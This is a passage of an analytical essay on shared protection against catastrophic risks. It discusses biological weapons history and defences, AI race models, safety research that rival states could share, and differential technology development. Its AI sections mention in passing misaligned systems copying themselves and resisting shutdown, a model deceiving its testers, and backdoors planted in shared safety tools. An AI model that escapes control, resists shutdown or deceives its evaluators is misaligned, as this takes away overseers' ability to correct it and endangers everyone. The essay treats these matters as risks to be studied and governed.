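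Ventilation and filters require less effort from the people they protect. A classroom air filter removes some of the germs an infected child breathes out before other children breathe them in. The school can exclude outsiders, but all the children inside share the cleaner air, and their families are less likely to catch an infection from them.

Equipment can still run short. In the spring of 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies, so masks were as much a rival good as vaccine doses. But masks are cheap and keep for years, and governments can buy them long before they need them. Stockpiled masks and air filters in schools give neighbouring countries no reason to worry. They are no less useful when other countries have them too, and less disease then comes in from abroad.

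### Why biodefence can look like attack

*Toward a culture and regime of transparency* (Bansak, 2011) points out that biological weapons meet both of Jervis's conditions for the worst kind of security dilemma, because attack has the advantage over defence and is hard to distinguish from it.

In *Pathogens as Weapons*, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2003) explains that attackers have the advantage because they can choose one disease and when to use it, while defenders have to prepare for many. A new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, far longer than a weapon. The Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster, which narrows the gap, but they still came too late for people infected in the first months.

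Telling defence from offence is hard because weapons programmes, vaccine research and ordinary biotechnology use much the same equipment, materials and skills. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz (2009) calls this the "multiuse dilemma". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but permits work for protective purposes. It doesn't define "protective" and has no system for checking that members comply.

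The kind of defensive research most likely to arouse suspicion is threat assessment, in which scientists study what weapons an enemy might be able to make, sometimes by making small amounts themselves. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small plant capable of producing biological agents and tested a bomblet of Soviet design. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal, but they had not reported some of it to the National Security Council or included it in the country's annual declarations to the United Nations. A foreign government that discovered such a project by spying would have had good reason to suspect an offensive weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* warns that research like this could create a "biological security dilemma" and a new arms race.

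During the Second World War, the Allies wrongly believed that Germany had a large biological weapons programme. Hitler had forbidden one, and German scientists did very little offensive research. The Allies' fear led them to start crash programmes of their own, for weapons as well as defences.

A defence might also make its owner more willing to attack. Germs are awkward weapons partly because they may infect the attacker's own side. A government has a strong reason not to release a contagious disease that would kill a third of its own people as well as a third of its enemy's. If it has secretly vaccinated its people, the disease would ruin only the enemy's country. The attacker also has the advantage of knowing which disease to vaccinate against, which the victim has to guess.

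Defences against biological weapons are less of a threat to deterrence by retaliation than missile defences may be, if Koblentz is right to doubt that biological weapons can provide such deterrence. Their effects are hard to predict, and they work best when the enemy knows nothing about them, so they are useless as a warning. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held missiles with chemical and biological warheads in reserve, but Israel and the United States did not know of them until 1995, so the missiles could not have deterred either country. Vaccination would also not protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation if the victim had nuclear weapons and knew who was responsible.

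The purpose of a vaccination campaign is not always obvious. In December 2002, shortly before it invaded Iraq, the United States began vaccinating soldiers and health workers against smallpox. The vaccinations were defensive in that they could not be used to attack anyone. They were also preparation for an invasion, and would have made it harder for Iraq to resist with smallpox if it had had any. The Iraqi government could reasonably have seen them as a sign that an attack was coming.

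### The Soviet smallpox weapon

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was turning it into a weapon. Henderson, who had run the eradication campaign, describes this secret work in *From Russia without love*. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Chas (2022) calls this a major breach of the letter and the spirit of the treaty. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov) in 1992.

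Eradicating smallpox made it more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and children grew up without immunity. Alibek later wrote that "the Kremlin perceived a military opportunity" in what others saw as a medical triumph. By his account, quoted in Physiology News, Soviet researchers began work on an improved smallpox weapon in 1981, the year after the WHO declared the disease eradicated.

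The programme may also have killed Soviet citizens. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, on the Aral Sea, after more than ten years without a case in the country. Ten people caught it and three died before local officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. The health authorities suspected the virus had come from Afghanistan. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they did not know that the defence ministry was running its largest biological test site on an island in the same sea. Nobody has proved that the site was the source.

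This doesn't mean that eradicating smallpox was a mistake. Eradication has saved something like 2 million lives a year, and a country can make up for much of the lost immunity by storing vaccine. But although Krahmann counts the removal of a threat as a public good, the removal of smallpox also gave the Soviet military a new way to threaten people. The disease's absence was therefore worth more to the Soviet government than to others.

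Fear seems to have played some part in the programme. The United States publicly gave up biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek was convinced for years that it was still developing them in secret. He changed his mind only after visiting American facilities during mutual inspections that ran into January 1992. He told The Independent that he then realised he had spent 17 years doing something he shouldn't have.

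Alibek had reasons to tell the story that way, since it made him look more like a frightened patriot than a willing weapons maker. If the story is true, it suggests that letting the other side's scientists look inside the laboratories reassured them, whereas announcing restraint had not. Earlier inspections still might not have ended the programme, because some of the people who ran it evidently wanted it for reasons other than fear of the Americans. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop its weapons work, but its head, Yury Kalinin, slipped a loophole into the order and then hid the order from the directors of the institutes.

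### Openness, broad protection and sharing

Koblentz still recommends stronger defences, because an attacker who expects a weapon to fail has less reason to use it. He also wants governments to be more open about these defences and share the results abroad, so that other states are not alarmed by them.

Openness works best for research that a government has no need to hide, such as hospital planning or the development of a vaccine for a known disease. It is harder for threat assessment, because a list of the attacks a country cannot stop would help an enemy. When the United States promised in 1970 to run its defensive programme as openly as possible, it made an exception for studies of its own vulnerabilities. These secret studies are also the most likely to frighten other states. Any rule that lets honest commercial laboratories protect their secrets will also help a dishonest one hide a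 weapon.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it was too weak to catch cheats and would intrude too much on everyone else. In December 2022, members agreed to set up a working group to consider transparency and verification, according to GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes measures in *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* that would give outsiders more information than the current voluntary reports without amounting to full verification. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) suggests judging a laboratory partly by how people run it. Warning signs would include unexplained work with high-risk agents, poor oversight and a refusal to accept audits or peer review. A government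 could fake good management, but it would have to keep up the pretense for many years in front of many employees, any of whom might defect.

Protection that works against any pathogen avoids much of the problem. A rival may infer from a vaccine against an obscure disease which weapon to expect. An air filter gives no such clue, and its designers don't have to make or study anything dangerous. Koblentz thought filtering the air in buildings was the most practical physical defence against a surprise attack because filters can run all the time, but in 2003 filtered buildings were expensive and rare outside the military. He was more doubtful about masks because people would have to know an attack was happening before they put them on.

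Filters and vaccines could still make a government somewhat less afraid that its own biological weapon would spread back home. The remedy is for other countries to have the same protection. If both sides have good filters, a released disease does less harm to everyone and neither side gains an advantage. This is why sharing matters more for defences against disease than for most medicines. A state that offers its filters or vaccine recipes to its rivals gives up the advantage in protection that might have made an attack tempting. The offer is also useful evidence of its intentions, because a government that planned to attack would be foolish to make it.

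Sharing vaccine recipes would be less reassuring if only a few countries had vaccine factories. The other countries would depend on promises of doses, which proved unreliable when vaccines were scarce during Covid-19.

### When the pandemic is deliberate

The conclusions about clean air and masks hardly change if someone starts a pandemic on purpose. Vaccine doses are just as scarce as in a natural pandemic, but a secret stockpile becomes more worrying than an open one because it might be meant to protect an attacker.

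The balance between shared benefit and risk varies most for genetic sequences. In a natural outbreak, almost everyone gains from publishing them quickly. An attacker could use some of the same information, and Koblentz recommends restricting access to dangerous pathogens and to certain research results. This seems to conflict with the Pandemic Agreement, but much depends on whether the disease is already spreading. Publishing the sequence of a virus that has reached fifty countries tells an attacker little new and helps everyone who is trying to stop it. The case for publishing details is much weaker when the pathogen exists only in a few freezers. Governments can also tell each other what their laboratories are doing, and let inspectors in, without making the methods public.

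Warnings also become more valuable, but governments have to know whom to believe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until members described it in court years later. The attacks failed because the cult had mistakenly used harmless versions. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

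An unexplained outbreak could start a war between states that had nothing to do with it. Koblentz imagines a terrorist group or a third country staging an attack on American forces so that another state gets the blame. A natural epidemic during a crisis might have the same effect. Two enemies would both be safer if investigators they trusted could quickly find out where a disease came from.

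## Protection against misaligned AI

An AI system that escaped human control and destroyed humanity would kill its builders along with their rivals, so preventing this is shared protection. But "AI safety" can also mean making a system reliably obey its owner, and some governments and companies argue that they can make AI safe only by building the most powerful system first. An obedient system adds to its owner's power, and being first is a positional good. A single project can pursue all three aims, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer's safety work protects or threatens them.

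### Three things called AI safety

Suppose a government trains an AI system to break into computer networks, and its researchers find a way to stop such systems from copying themselves onto other machines and resisting shutdown. This method can protect everyone, and the government can share it with a rival without losing it. The government has good reason to do so, because a system that escaped from the rival's laboratory might do as much harm as one that escaped from its own.

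The researchers then get the system to follow orders more reliably. Accidents become less likely, but the government can now order an attack on the rival's power grid and expect the system to carry it out. The rival is now in more danger, even though the system isn't misaligned.

The government also wants its system to be better than anyone else's. It may sincerely believe this would make the world safer, but only one country can be ahead, and every improvement in a rival's system makes the lead worth less.

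One technique can serve several of these aims. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This makes harmful answers rarer and the model more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety research that improves performance. A company that publishes such a technique protects other people and gives up some of its advantage over competitors.

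### One careless developer or one careful leader

How much a careful developer can protect everyone else depends on what happens after the first very powerful system exists. If other developers go on to build their own, safety is roughly a weakest-link good. Imagine five developers, each with a 5% chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the total only falls to 19%, but if all five do, it falls to 5%. (Under Hirshleifer's strict rule only the worst developer would count, whereas here each one adds some risk.)

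Safety is closer to a best-shot good if the first safe system makes later ones less dangerous. Its developer could publish the method that made it safe, or use the system to repair software weaknesses that a misaligned AI might exploit. Publishing the method helps only if other developers use it. The leader could also use force to stop anyone else from building a powerful system. That would protect other countries from misaligned AI by putting them at the leader's mercy, which is close to what Kissinger meant by absolute security.

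Whether a company can defend racing as a service to others depends on whether only the first system built matters or every system adds risk. Suppose a careless company is building a system with a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful company, whose system would have a 10% chance, is deciding whether to compete. If only the first system matters and the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, its entry lowers the risk from 40% to 25%. If both systems will be built and either could independently cause a disaster, its entry raises the risk to 46%.

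Even when only the first system matters, race pressure can cancel the safety benefit of the careful company competing. If the pressure raises that company's risk to 25% and the careless company's to 55%, the average is back at 40%. The careful company might still make a lot of money from competing.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race would erode people's caution if only the first AI mattered. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

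A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

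- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε × *se*/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which gives

s = μ / (en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

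The same reasoning applies when every team's capability is public. If the leading team is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level of *s* − Δ. That is worth doing if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, unless its lead is large enough to allow total safety. When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions than less capable ones.

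The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

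More surprisingly, risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think keeping progress secret may sometimes help, though secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

All the danger in this model comes from enmity, or how much each team minds another team winning. A disaster is equally bad for every team, so if none of them minded who won, they would all take every precaution. A small prize for winning can therefore lead teams to neglect a much larger shared interest in avoiding disaster. The model also leaves out everyone outside the race, most of whom would lose as much from a disaster without having had any chance at the prize.

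*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why an AI developer can't avoid the risk by letting a competitor go first. A developer that waits would still be destroyed by another developer's mistake, whereas an oil company that lets a competitor drill the first well in a doubtful field loses nothing if the well is dry. Because waiting offers no protection, the players in the paper's model race however large the catastrophe might be.

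### Safety gains spent on speed

A technical breakthrough in safety might not solve the problem, even though everyone could use it. Developers can respond to safer technology by going faster, just as some drivers speed up when they get better brakes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit they would lose in this way. The model covers the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize but gives safety researchers less time to learn. The odds follow a contest formula like the one for armies, but based on finishing dates. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three,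 so the losers of the race can still destroy everyone, unlike the losing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Each company has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. If a common rule bound all three, they would accept the month whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company acting alone requires a reduction of at least

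Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The *N* in the first term is there because each company counts only its own third of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from the other companies. With *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a company acting alone will wait another month only if that reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

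When the three companies race, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and chose κ to make the companies race at the speed in that scenario, so these figures are illustrative. If the chance under racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

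If safety research became a quarter more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For larger improvements too, the faster race would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain. If every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety instead of a twentieth, the risk would still be 54% with racing, compared with 4% under a common rule.

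These results depend heavily on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from an extra month, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

On 29 September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is an attempt to improve safety without limiting speed. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast they may develop AI. Gan expects it to reduce the risk somewhat without slowing the race. That seems right, because each company would still gain as much as before from finishing early.

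Gan's other remedy is for every company to publish its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But foreign companies, which the model leaves out, could read the publications too.

### The case for keeping a lead

A government that trusts its own developers more than its rival's may want them to be far ahead, so that they have time to be careful. The Δ/*e* formula supports this, since a leader that is barely ahead has to skip nearly every precaution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also gives a political reason. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

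In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider the most ambitious version, a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. They grant that one central body could impose safeguards and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. But the project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep its own AI under control and keep its leaders from seizing power. They rate its risks of war and loss of control as high, and would prefer that governments build the means to halt AI development everywhere.

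A lead makes other people safer only if its holder uses the time to make its AI safer. A company that is six months ahead and stops for six months of testing has no lead left. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In Gan's model, a delay of up to 12 months can reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% if all three companies slow down together, but 47% is still a terrible risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

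Trying to keep a lead may also make the other side more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how a government would behave, but Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this result. The leader's extra caution might not make up for the follower's recklessness, especially if both eventually build the AI.

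Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. People who favour racing to build it often think of the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning and rejects it, arguing that racing increases the risks to the racer, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

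In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might go to war to prevent that. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power might also be too powerful to control, and a government that did control it could overpower its own citizens. They conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma, much like Jervis's Stag Hunt.

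Whether a state gains by racing a rival that holds back depends on the chance of losing control of the AI. Suppose the state values having superintelligence alone at 1, developing it slowly together with its rival at 0.8, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 minus the chance of losing control. At a 10% chance, racing is worth 0.9, which is better than cooperating. At 30%, it is worth only 0.7, so the state does better by holding back too, although it might still race if it expected the rival to.

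Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control is a kind of shared protection, because a government that learns of it has less reason to race. Evidence about who is ahead can give a government more reason to race. A single published test might provide both kinds of evidence, by showing that a model deceives its testers and that it is the most capable model in the world.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will restrain each other through threats. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks, then by bombing data centres if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They still want the United States to compete, and recommend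 that it make more AI chips at home. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, which would protect rival states as well.

Mutual sabotage would buy time without requiring trust, but it would be precarious. Barnett and Scher point out that developers' security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival governments monitor their work and interfere with it. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change. A government might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, or respond to sabotage with war. This kind of deterrence could slow the race, but a verified agreement would do so with less risk.

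### What rivals could safely study together

Even governments that want to cooperate on AI safety may worry that the research will help their rival. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which it could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could reveal secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
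- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge four areas of research by these risks.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Extra help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if both sides check only claims they already know about | Possible, since inspectors might learn about chips and security | A backdoor could let a cheat appear honest |
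| **Protocols** | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct access to AI systems, but states may push rules that favour them |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, since the same tools speed up other research | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect | Possible, since testing methods can improve a model | Likely in tests of cyberattacks or weapons | Possible if testers get access to models |

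Verification means checking a claim, for example that a data centre used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Inspectors need to learn only whether the claim is true, so the work need not help anyone build a better model. Two governments are also more likely to trust a verification device they designed together. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find faults.

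Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need). They mostly consist of what both sides already know, so agreeing on them reveals little. Governments have long agreed on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. Standards can still favour one side. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese bodies have pushed through some telecommunications standards that help Chinese firms, though the researchers consider such misuse the exception.

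Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that researchers from both countries use to study safety could also train a more dangerous model. The benefits also spread quickly. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research around the world. This was good for science, but a government trying to stay ahead might have preferred to keep the discovery at home.

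Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are risky to share because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full ability. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. A rival who learned such a trick during joint testing could use it immediately. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would also let a hostile developer measure its own progress. Joint tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk.

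Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better places to start, without ruling out the other two. Their argument about the risks is convincing, but they didn't set out to compare the benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. Neither area will by itself align an AI system with its developers' intentions. Verification is more valuable than protocols, because in a Stag Hunt each side needs to know that the other is holding back.

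### Agreements between rivals

In May 2026 an international meeting in Singapore produced a new version of the Singapore Consensus, a list of the research problems that AI safety researchers consider most urgent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They wrote that companies and countries compete over AI capabilities but often have a mutual interest in research on managing the risks, at least where that research doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

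Such a list is a nonrival good, and drawing it up required very little of the competing companies. It doesn't commit anyone to doing the research, publishing the results or slowing down. This is probably why so many rivals could agree on it.

Chinese proposals go further towards common institutions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system of AI governance. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one at Cambridge led the project, and most contributors came from Chinese institutions and companies. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

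The World Internet Conference complains that some countries use export controls to gain a strategic advantage, and blames a "zero-sum game mindset" for leaving less room for cooperation. The complaint has some merit, because a government trying to hold back another country's AI industry will find it harder to persuade that country to slow down for safety. But advanced chips are rivalrous and excludable, and buying more of them would improve China's position in the race. A shared system for reporting AI accidents would protect both Americans and Chinese, while ending export controls would help China catch up with the United States, so a country could support either policy without the other.

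The two governments have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

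The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

Rival governments can easily agree to keep humans in control of their weapons because neither wants to lose control of its own. Human control protects both from accidents, but a government could keep the promise while building controllable weapons as fast as it can. A channel for discussing incidents may be more useful. If an AI system caused damage in both countries, each government could ask the other what had happened before deciding it was under attack.

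### Anthropic's six weeks

Many people who build AI would like its development to slow down, but don't want to be the only ones slowing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

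Amodei had long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that this was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first big stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

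The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to speed up its own research. Lifland estimates that, if this rule applied throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that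 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. But they would have to be very wrong for Anthropic's measures to provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

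A much greater sacrifice by one company might not be enough either. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The chance would fall to about 61% even if the other two didn't respond, so most of the benefit comes from the first company's own cut. That company's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

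Anthropic's delay may still protect people in ways that its length doesn't measure. If the extra work makes its next model less likely to escape control, that removes one weak link. Better security keeps the weights away from criminals, which helps everyone, and from competitors, which mostly helps Anthropic. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones. If Anthropic publishes what it learns, other companies can use it without slowing down, although Gan's results suggest that they would respond by going faster, which would offset some of the added safety.

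## Using differential and defensive technology to supply shared protection

Differential technology development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Its supporters hope it can supply shared protection even while states and companies compete. If vaccines, air filters and secure software arrive before the dangers they guard against, people everywhere are safer without anyone having to win a race. This works best for protections that anyone can copy, such as a fix for a software flaw. It works less well for the AI systems that find the flaws, because they can also help attackers and their owners have reasons to keep them from rivals.

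### From Bostrom to Buterin

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology that is feasible and profitable, and that a single breach of a ban could be fatal with some technologies. But people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore introduced "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

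The proposal had a competitive side from the start. Bostrom considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, but welcomed it if it came from countries "we identify as responsible", because it would increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Superiority is a positional good, and those potential enemies would presumably disagree about which countries are responsible. Yet in the same essay he recommends gradually moving away from seeking national security through unilateral strength, towards an international system that can prevent arms races.

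Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. The published version is titled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). The paper identifies three classes of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. In a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, defines them roughly as follows.

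| Class | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a power station, locks on nuclear weapons |
| **Defensive** | Leaves the risky technology alone but limits the harm | Seat belts, vaccines |
| **Substitute** | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

A safety technology protects others only if the owner of the dangerous technology installs it and uses it properly. For example, the American military resented the Permissive Action Links, the code locks on its nuclear weapons. Sandberg notes that it was slow to introduce them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Defensive technology doesn't need the owner's cooperation. A school can install air filters without persuading anyone to give up a biological weapon.

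Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a programme for defensive technology in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. The programme is called d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", though the "d" also stands for "differential", "decentralized" and "democratic". A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin 2025), describes work in four domains.

| Domain | Examples |
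|---|---|
| **Physical** | Solar panels and batteries that make communities less dependent on a central supply |
| **Biological** | Wastewater monitoring, cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines |
| **Cyber** | Secure hardware, and mathematical proofs that a program does what its designers intended |
| **Information** | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts |

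Buterin wants these defences to be decentralised partly so that they still work when the people in charge are themselves the danger. He suspects that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and he complains that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easier they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as their protector and staying in power permanently.

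Decentralisation also makes it harder for a government to deny protection to its rivals. Even if a government refuses to export a vaccine, it can't easily recall published instructions for making one.

### The argument and its five premises

The case for supplying shared protection in this way depends on five premises:

1. People can recognise defensive technology in advance.
2. Governments, funders or companies can steer development towards it.
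3. The advantage it gives to defence lasts as both sides invest more.
4. The protection reaches others, including rival states.
5. It doesn't free its holder to attack.

The first three premises could be true of a defence that one country builds and keeps for itself. That defence would be useful to the country, but it would be shared protection only if the fourth premise were also true. The fifth premise is a separate problem, which missile defences illustrate.

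### Recognising defensive technology

Inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg also describes Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

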